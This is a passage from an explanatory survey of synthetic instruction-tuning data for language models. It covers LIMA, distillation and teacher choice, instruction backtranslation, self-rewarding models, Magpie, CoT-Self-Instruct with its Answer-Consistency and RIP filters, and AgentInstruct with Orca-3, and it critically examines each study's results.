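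The narrow data was an exception, closing about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and almost two-thirds for the 13B model. Some of this gain may reflect format, because the test accepts only an exact match with a stored answer, which favors the short answers the models learned from the narrow data over the long ones they learned from the broad data. The researchers suspected that the mismatch between conversational data and the benchmarks caused the declines. They also noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used reinforcement learning.

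### How far 1,000 examples can go

If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, a small amount of good data should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that further training teaches it which format to use with people.

They tested the idea with 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. After fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, they asked crowdworkers to compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models:

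| Compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA also beat a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which had trained on 52 times as many examples.

In separate tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as much data from one forum brought no improvement. Filtering the data for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped. In another experiment, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%.

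These results measure the preferences of human or model judges, the kind of evaluation that had misled Gudibande and colleagues. The LIMA team did check 50 of the model's answers by hand and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. They also warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that writing its training examples took a great deal of effort.

Much of that effort may be unnecessary. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on them won 46% of comparisons against the same model trained on LIMA's data and lost 28%. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca or on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. ChatGPT had given most of the longest examples only middling ratings.

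Judges often favour long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length explained the result. Their model's answers were about as long as the LIMA-trained model's, which suggests that length did not explain that result. In a separate study, people preferred their model to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. Participants were told to ignore length, but the preferred model wrote longer answers, so the human result is less clear. On tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, the model did about as well as its rivals or somewhat better.

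Later work has challenged the idea that general examples are enough. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific data gave much better results on school mathematics and on questions that require several steps. Narrow data had also worked well in the imitation study.

Style and ability may also be harder to separate than the 2023 debate assumed, because setting out an answer clearly can apparently help a model find the right one. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave every training response the same systematic structure. The student model learned more from this data than from a stronger model's original, more complex reasoning.

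### Teaching the reasoning as well as the answer

One reply to the critique was that the teacher's answers had contained too little to learn from. The Orca project of 2023 had GPT-4 add an explanation of how it reached each answer, called an explanation trace (Kim, Suk and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, 2024).

In the train example, a bare answer would be "about 61.5 miles per hour". A trace would also explain that the passenger must arrive by 12:07, which leaves 147 minutes. Subtracting 30 minutes at stations leaves 117 minutes to cover 120 miles. A student trained on the trace practises each step as well as the final number. It could still learn to write plausible but wrong steps, and the teacher's answer can be wrong even when it comes with an explanation.

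By 2026, leading AI companies considered imitation a serious threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It alleged that they were trying to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and tool use. Some of DeepSeek's prompts reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, which would produce traces much like Orca's. In November 2026, a Reuters review of more than 300 documents found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026).

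Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its report does not measure how much their models gained. Gudibande and colleagues had called imitation only "a moderate concern" for companies, but they had also predicted that broad imitation could work with far more data or better pretrained models. The alleged campaigns involved more than 180 times as many exchanges as there were examples in the paper's broad dataset, and pretrained models had improved greatly since 2023.

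### What makes a good teacher

Alpaca, WizardLM and Orca used different teachers, students, tests and amounts of data, so their results can't show which teacher was best. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, AgoraBench, that changes only the teacher. They had six models write data in three ways: creating new tasks with answers, answering existing tasks, and improving existing examples. Each model produced 10,000 examples per method in each of three areas: mathematics, code and general instructions. The student was always the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

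They measured the share of a performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{reference} - \text{base}} \times 100$$

Here, "base" is the score of the pretrained model before fine-tuning, and "reference" is the score of Meta's own instruction-tuned version. If the base model scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 50, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. A negative number means that the data made the model worse. The table gives averages over the three subjects:

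| Teacher | Teacher's own test score | New tasks | New answers | Improved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o was the best at writing new tasks, while Claude was the best at improving existing ones. Some weak models did surprisingly well. When creating new coding tasks, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 55.7% of the gap, compared with 23.4% for Claude and 12.6% for the largest Llama. A student trained on coding examples that GPT-4o had tried to improve did worse than the base model.

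Kim and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model solves problems and how useful its generated data is. But the study compared only six teacher models, so it could easily have missed a moderate link, and the two best problem-solvers were also the two best teachers overall. Measures of the data itself, such as task difficulty and answer quality, predicted about a third of the variation in student models' gains.

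In mathematics and general instructions, 50,000 examples from GPT-4o-mini worked better than 10,000 from GPT-4o and cost less than a third as much. Prompts refined for more than two hours beat prompts written in under ten minutes by an average of four percentage points. Asking for the data in JSON, a machine-readable format, lowered the result by a similar amount.

Other studies support the finding that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 teachers with five pretrained models and found that the match between teacher and student mattered. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) trained 240 students on data in six languages and found that Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. A teacher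 from the student's own model family was among the best two for three of the four pretrained models.

The same pattern appears when the data contains long reasoning. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each set of solutions. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 61.9 after learning from a teacher of the same size and 55.8 after learning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored higher than the small teacher on the same tests.

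Yang and colleagues suggest that useful reasoning should be new to the student but not completely foreign to it. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, uses the probability p that the student gives to each token of the teacher's solution before training. A token's rank is its place among all the tokens the student might have written next, with 1 for the most likely:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \text{rank}_t}{\sum_t -\log p_t}$$

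A lower ratio is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 2%, so that −log p is about 3.9. The ratio is 3 / 3.9 ≈ 0.8 if the token is the student's third choice, and 30 / 3.9 ≈ 7.7 if it is the thirtieth. The third-choice token offers something new that the student could nearly have produced itself. Across the five students, the rank correlation between this measure and performance after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect match.

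A teacher's own training still matters. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as teachers. Students learned more from the version that had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning than from the one with supervised fine-tuning alone. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models, likewise found that a preference-tuned teacher was always substantially better during supervised fine-tuning.

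The best choice of teacher also depends on the student's stage of training. In pretraining, the Ministral models learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but after pretraining they benefited from a more capable teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a teacher weaker than the student can help during pretraining.

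## 2023–2025: Grounding, self-grading and reasoning before writing

Distillation cannot help the developer of the strongest model, because there is no better model to learn from. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere looked for ways to get better instruction data without a stronger model. The two main problems remaining from Self-Instruct were that many of the generated answers were wrong and that the generated tasks stayed close to the examples in the prompt.

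### Instruction backtranslation

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took answers from human-written web pages and had a model write only the instructions, which is a form of grounding. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where researchers create extra training pairs by having a model translate good sentences back into the source language.

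The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection, but in reverse, so that it learns to predict the instruction from the response.
2. This reversed model writes an instruction for each of about 502,000 web passages. A passage is the text under one heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long.
3. Another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, grades every new pair on a five-point scale.
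4. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA on the seed pairs plus the best new ones. The resulting model grades all the candidates again, and its selection becomes the training data for the final model.

The strictest selection kept the 41,821 pairs graded 4.5 or higher, or about 8%. In one example, a passage describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts became the response to "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." Not every response fits its instruction as well. An advertisement for a firm that coaches people with disabilities in sport was paired with an instruction written as if by the firm's owner, asking what to include in materials for parents. The advertisement could serve as the material, but it doesn't answer the question.

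With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter model, called Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, compared with 62.7% for LIMA and 71.8% for Guanaco, a model trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, adding unselected pairs didn't improve results, but adding selected pairs did, up to about 40,000 examples. The same proportional increase in data raised the win rate about 3.5 times as much with these pairs as with Alpaca's data. Used alone, the selected pairs were no better than the human-written seed data, and combining the two gave the best results.

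Fine-tuning seems to have given Humpback little new knowledge. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, Humpback scored 59.0 without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 54.8 for untuned LLaMA. But untuned LLaMA could already score 63.4 with five worked examples in the prompt.

The paper's example of better mathematical reasoning is also flawed. A jogger runs a three-mile course twice, in 20 and 25 minutes, and the model must find the average speed. The seed model counted only one lap and answered 4 miles per hour. Humpback correctly divided six miles by 45 minutes, but gave the result as 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8.

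### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own responses, rather than text that people wrote, as in backtranslation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 Open Assistant pairs and 1,630 examples of grading. They made the grading examples by having a version of the model write evaluations and keeping those that ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

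For each new prompt, the model writes four responses. It grades each one three times using a five-point rubric covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades form a preference pair, unless all the grades are equal.

Training on these pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO minimises

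$$-\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the round, β is a constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. Each pair's influence is proportional to σ(−u), which falls from 0.5 at u = 0 to about 0.05 at u = 3, so a pair that the model already separates clearly changes it very little.

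The researchers ran two rounds of this:

| Training so far | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when grading | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed pairs only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Seed pairs and grading examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Plus 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Plus 6,942 more | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares two models' answers. The final model beat Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on this test.

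The model became a better judge as well as a better writer, but most of the improvement in judging came from the grading examples, which depended on human rankings. Two rounds of self-grading added only three points. The responses also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favour long answers. In a blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions, but people can have the same bias.

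The model did not improve on tasks with a definite right answer. Over the two rounds, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

The process also relied on a separate model. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, wrote the new prompts using the Self-Instruct method. In a small check, the self-rewarding models could write usable prompts too.

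The researchers also tried fine-tuning on the model's best responses without using pairs. Adding 11,254 responses with perfect grades brought no improvement: the resulting model won 29% of head-to-head comparisons, and the model trained only on seed data won 30%. Fine-tuning on the top-graded examples had worked well in backtranslation, where the responses contained information from outside the model. Training a model on its own top-graded answers reinforces what it already does, while preference pairs also teach it what to avoid.

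### Magpie

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed the examples and almost everything else from the prompt. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply begins. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's message. The model continues the text by writing what a user might plausibly ask, such as how to handle stress or what "sdrawkcaB" means. A program then puts this request into the full template, and the model answers it.

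It is not obvious why this works, because fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the response, so the model isn't directly trained to write requests. Xu and colleagues found that the method worked even for models trained this way. They suspect that models retain some implicit memory of the instructions in their training data, but they left the question open.

The method is very cheap. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced three million examples at about $0.12 per thousand, or roughly $360 in total. The 70-billion-parameter version produced another million at $1.10 per thousand. To compare methods fairly, the researchers also ran Self-Instruct with the 8-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on each dataset:

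| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Magpie | 100,000 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Magpie, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| The same instructions, answered by Qwen2 7B | 300,000 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Meta's own tuning | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 |

Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user requests, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The AlpacaEval 2 scores here include a correction for answer length.

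Magpie scored nearly three times as high as Self-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, with the same generator and number of examples. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Magpie's greater variety, because the Self-Instruct tasks mostly followed the patterns of the seed tasks. They also argue that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the answers. But switching to Qwen2 for the answers cut the AlpacaEval 2 score by a third and left it barely above WildChat's, which fits that claim poorly.

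The data is also self-generated only in a loose sense, because a tuned model wrote it and the researchers used it to train the untuned version of the same model. Meta had already tuned the generator on more than 10 million examples, so Magpie may largely have recovered the results of that private training, but the recovery was incomplete. More than half of the requests from the 70-billion-parameter generator were for information, and a model trained on a filtered selection of them scored 47.9 on GSM8K, against 71.7 for Meta's version. Adding 150,000 examples steered towards mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1. Without those examples, the model also refused 80% of jailbreak attempts, against 93% for Meta's version.

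### CoT-Self-Instruct

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) kept the seed tasks but had the model write out step-by-step reasoning about them, called a chain of thought (CoT), before writing a new task.

There are two versions. For questions with a checkable answer, the model gets two seed questions and writes a new one of similar difficulty. It then solves its question step by step, and its final answer becomes the training target. For open-ended tasks, the model lists what two seed prompts have in common, makes a plan and then writes a new prompt. Given requests for a retirement toast and a thank-you note, it might note that both call for short, personal writing for an occasion, and ask for a speech welcoming someone to a choir. Both seeds come from the same category because mixing categories, such as storytelling and programming, could produce unnatural tasks.

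The generated tasks still vary in quality, so Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues filter them, using a different method for each version.

### How Answer-Consistency works

The filter for checkable questions is called Answer-Consistency. The model answers each new question several times without seeing its earlier solution. If the most common answer differs from the target, the program discards the question.

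Here is an invented example with eight attempts per question. The last two rows use the same question: how many different bracelets can you make from six beads, each red or blue, if turning or flipping a bracelet doesn't make it a new one? The correct answer is 13, but anyone who forgets about flipping gets 14.

| Question | Target | Sampled answers | Decision | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
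| How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? | 47 | 47 seven times, 53 once | Keep | Yes |
| What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers? | 380 | 400 eight times | Discard | Yes, the target is wrong |
| Six-bead bracelets | 13 | 14 five times, 13 three times | Discard | No, the target is correct |
| Six-bead bracelets | 14 | 14 five times, 13 three times | Keep | No, the target is wrong |

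The filter removes a good but hard question when its target is correct, even though a question that a model answers correctly three times out of eight gives GRPO a strong training signal. It keeps the same question when the target contains the model's usual mistake, which is worse because GRPO would then reward the wrong answer.

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch can mean either that the target is wrong or that the question is too hard. They argue that the target is still somewhat trustworthy, because the model had more information when it created the problem than when it later tries to solve it. The usual alternative, Self-Consistency, ignores the target and keeps a question if at least half of the sampled answers agree. It would keep the bracelet question in both cases.

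In the main experiment, Answer-Consistency kept 2,926 of 5,000 questions. Only 646 of 5,000 passed when the generator wrote its target answers without reasoning.

### How RIP works

Open-ended tasks have no target answer to compare responses against, so the researchers use a version of Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which judges a prompt by the worst response to it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues had introduced RIP earlier that year in *R.I.P.* (2025).

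Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt at 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and four responses to another at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. RIP ranks the first prompt higher because its lowest score is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the second, even though the second produced the best response. The reasoning is that a model has to guess what an unclear prompt means. If the prompt is "Write about the bank", some responses will be about rivers and others about money, and at least one is likely to be about the wrong subject.

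The original method samples 64 responses per prompt and sets thresholds for three measures: the reward of the worst response, its length, and the gap between the best and worst rewards. *CoT-Self-Instruct* uses only the lowest reward. It reports that a single threshold for all prompts changed the mix of topics, because some topics score lower than others. It therefore generates 32 new prompts from each pair of seeds and keeps the one whose lowest reward is highest.

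Filtering WildChat prompts with RIP raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of a model based on Llama 3.1 8B by 9.4 points compared with unfiltered prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) offers an explanation based on DPO. Better prompts raise the quality of the rejected response, which narrows the gap within each pair, and pairs with a narrow gap have more influence on training. *AIR* (2025) also found that prompts whose responses received similar scores worked best, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

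But a low score can also mean that a prompt is clear but difficult, and RIP can't distinguish the two cases. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which deals with questions about images, does nearly the opposite and keeps only the prompts on which four models disagree. Its rationale is that disagreement often indicates complex or ambiguous cases from which a model can learn a lot.

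### How CoT-Self-Instruct compares with other data

For the reasoning experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote the questions and answers. The seeds were 893 questions from s1k, a set chosen for difficulty and variety. The researchers then trained the pretrained version, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO. They tested it on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

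| Training questions | Number | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.4 | 10.6 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| s1k | 893 | 68.6 | 18.5 | 51.3 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 10,000 | 79.0 | 13.3 | 62.5 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, reasoned answers | 5,000 | 81.1 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
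| The same, Self-Consistency | 3,467 | 83.6 | 18.5 | 68.5 | 44.1 | 53.6 |
| The same, RIP | 2,254 | 84.5 | 21.2 | 65.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 84.9 | 20.4 | 62.2 | 44.4 | 53.0 |
| The same, Self-Consistency | 4,034 | 85.2 | 22.5 | 67.8 | 44.9 | 55.1 |
| The same, RIP | 2,419 | 85.7 | 24.4 | 70.5 | 44.4 | 56.2 |
| The same, Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 86.5 | 24.6 | 72.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
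| The same, more questions | 10,000 | 86.7 | 26.7 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 58.7 |

Before filtering, CoT-Self-Instruct beat plain Self-Instruct by 10.3 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from reasoning about the answers, which Self-Instruct could also do. Planning the questions added the other 3.5 points, and filtering with Answer-Consistency added another 4.2.

The generated questions also beat s1k, 54.2 to 44.6, when the researchers used only 893 of them. They weren't necessarily better questions in general. The s1k questions may have been too hard for a small pretrained model to learn from, and the 4,096-token limit on responses would have ruled out long solutions.

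An experiment in the paper's appendix shows how much the results depended on the generator. Qwen3-4B could already reason well, so training Qwen3-4B-Base on its answers was a form of distillation. When the base model supplied the answers instead, the average score was 42.5 with the planned questions and 42.2 with ordinary ones. When the base model also wrote the questions, and its most common answer to each became the training target, the average was 42.3 with planning and 42.5 with plain Self-Instruct. This last setup, which is self-generation in the strict sense, still raised the score by about six points over the untrained model, but planning did not help.

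For open-ended tasks, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on 5,000 prompts from each source. An outside reward model chose the preference pairs, and two OpenAI models judged the results:

| Training prompts | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
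| WildChat | 49.1 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| WildChat, RIP | 57.6 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct, RIP | 55.2 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 58.5 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, RIP | 63.2 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

Planning helped more here, adding 6.5 points to Self-Instruct's average. The form of planning mattered, because a prompt that only asked the model to reason first scored 46.6, slightly below Self-Instruct. RIP helped the human-written prompts most, probably because they were the noisiest, but it slightly lowered CoT-Self-Instruct's scores on Arena-Hard.

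The generated prompts also outperformed human prompts in online DPO, in which the model writes new responses throughout training. Training on CoT-Self-Instruct prompts filtered with RIP gave an average score of 67.1, compared with 63.1 for WildChat prompts. However, the generated prompts were seeded with about 4,000 WildChat prompts that RIP had already selected, so they were based on some of the best human examples.

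### Can a model recognise quality that it can't reliably produce?

Backtranslation, self-rewarding and Answer-Consistency all assume that it can. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives this assumption a precise form, the generation-verification gap. It is the amount by which average quality rises when a judge's scores determine how much weight each response gets:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average quality after weighting} - \text{average quality before}$$

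Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. The gap would be zero if the model accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, or if it gave the same response every time and so had nothing to choose between.

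By this measure, a judge can be poor and still useful. In the backtranslation study, an expert labelled 250 pairs and found 20% of them to be of high quality. Li and colleagues compared three graders on these pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 examples chosen by each:

| Grader | Selected pairs that were good | Good pairs that it found | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
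| First-round model | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| Second-round model | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

Even the first-round model more than doubled the share of good examples, although it missed nearly all of the good ones. The win rates have a standard error of about three percentage points, so the first two are too close to tell apart.

How well a model judges responses also depends heavily on the grading prompt. Yuan and colleagues tried the backtranslation study's prompt on their own seed-trained model. The model agreed with human rankings of response pairs only 26.6% of the time, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with those rankings. With their own rubric, which adds up points one at a time, the same model agreed with people 65.1% of the time.

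The 2025 results give some support to both sides. Answer-Consistency used no information from outside Qwen3-4B, yet it raised the score after training from 50.9 to 54.2, even with the same number of questions. Checks by the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base were less dependable. Filtering by agreement among its answers raised the average score for two sets of questions, by 0.8 and 2.1 points, but lowered it by 0.7 for a third. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) makes agreement within a single model the goal of training, though such agreement doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

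*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for self-grading. It analyses a simplified system in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The paper cites experiments from 2025 in which this reward outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That is plausible when the model's most likely answer is usually correct, because training then makes the model give that answer more consistently.

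The same reward strengthens a habitual mistake. Suppose the model answers the bracelet question with 14 at a probability of 0.6 and with 13 at 0.3, and treat each answer as a complete response. The reward is log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for the wrong answer and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for the correct one, so training makes the model even more likely to give the wrong answer in the next round. More samples from the same model would only confirm the error, but a short program that lists all 64 arrangements of the beads and removes the duplicates would expose it.

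## 2024–2025: Generators that divide the work and use tools

From 2024, researchers built generators that could run programs, look things up and revise a task before accepting it. They also divided the work among several roles, each with its own prompt. Microsoft's AgentInstruct relied mainly on dividing the work. Self-Challenging Agents, a method from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, relied more on tools. In this method, a model explores an environment and writes code to check each task it proposes.

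### AgentInstruct: one document, many tasks

*AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) started from raw text and source code instead of seed tasks. Documents are plentiful and varied, so the generated tasks are less likely to follow a few patterns the way Self-Instruct's did. The system covers 17 skills, from reading comprehension to controlling a web browser. For each skill, the researchers built three stages of agents, which they call flows.

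One example starts with a web article on uric acid, which the body makes when it breaks down certain compounds in food.

1. **Content transformation.** For reading comprehension, the program picks one of nine agents at random. Each rewrites a text in a particular form, such as a debate, a meeting transcript or a poem. In this case, the agent turned the article into an argument that high uric acid may raise the risk of cardiovascular disease, although nobody has conclusively shown that it is a cause.
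2. **Instruction generation.** Other agents write questions about the passage, and the researchers had compiled 43 types for them to cover. One agent asked which of five statements would most strengthen the argument. The best choice is that many patients with cardiovascular disease have high uric acid. Another option, that exercise does not affect uric acid levels, is beside the point.
3. **Refinement.** A suggester agent proposes ways to make the question harder, and an editor agent carries them out. One suggestion was to add an option that appears to support the argument but says nothing about cause. The editor replaced a weak option with a study linking uric acid to other risk factors for the disease. It replaced another with a clinical trial in which lowering uric acid did not reduce the disease.

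The new question requires more careful reading, but it isn't clearly better. The clinical trial option weakens the argument, so a reader can rule it out quickly. The best answer is poor evidence because it gives no comparison with people who don't have the disease. The refinement stage made the wrong options more elaborate but didn't fix the missing comparison.

Some refinement agents change the passage instead of the question. They may remove the information needed to answer the question, or alter the facts to reverse the answer. A model trained on such pairs has to read the passage, because the same question can have different answers when the text changes.

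For tool use, an agent may start from the description of a single function, such as one that lists the foods in a nutrition database. It then invents the rest of the library, including functions that search the database and create a meal plan. Other agents write requests for this library. Some requests omit a detail that a function requires, and others need a function that doesn't exist. In these cases, the right response is to ask a question or stop. In one example, a user wants to correct the calorie count of a dish, and the assistant asks for the dish's ID number.

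Mitra and colleagues use "agent" loosely to mean a language model with a role, instructions and, optionally, tools. None of the agents in the uric acid example ran a program or saw anyone attempt the question. Together, they are closer to a longer version of Evol-Instruct, with a separate prompt for each job, than to an agent that acts and learns from the result. The researchers mention that the system can also use search engines, code interpreters and verification steps.

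### What Orca-3 gained, and from what

The Microsoft team used GPT-4 as the teacher to generate about 22 million prompt-response pairs. They added 3.8 million pairs from earlier Orca projects and public datasets, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model from the company Mistral, on all 25.8 million. Training took about 200 hours on 152 graphics processors. They compared the resulting model, Orca-3, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral's own tuned version of the same model. They also trained a control model, Orca-2.5, on only the 3.8 million older pairs.

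| Test | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (admissions tests and other exams) | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 44.7 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 17.1 | 13.5 | 24.8 | 55.0 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |

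AgentInstruct reported relative improvements over Mistral-7B-Instruct of 40% on AGIEval (16 percentage points) and 54% on GSM8K (29 points). Orca-2.5, the control model trained without any AgentInstruct data, already had about 70% of the GSM8K advantage. It had only about 13% of the AGIEval advantage, so most of that gain came with the new data.

Medical questions provide the best evidence that the new data taught a skill and not just a style. On PubMedQA, Orca-3 scored 27.8 when answering from memory, about the same as Orca-2.5 and an earlier Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the researchers supplied relevant documents, Orca-3's score rose to 58.2, while Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 30.2 and Orca-2.5 fell to 19.0. AgentInstruct's examples of answering from documents had not used medical sources, so Orca-3 had apparently learned a general skill of using a text to answer questions.

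Orca-3 scored 9.55 out of 10 on the team's own test, Orca-Bench, against 8.31 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These results are less informative because the test questions came from the same flows as the training data, and GPT-4 supplied the reference answers.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the agents. Orca-3 trained on nearly seven times as many examples as Orca-2.5, and the new examples also covered different skills and used different source documents. To measure the agents' contribution, the researchers would have had to give GPT-4 the same documents with one ordinary prompt per skill, generate the same number of pairs and train another model on them. They did not report such an experiment, though even one with a few hundred thousand pairs would have helped.

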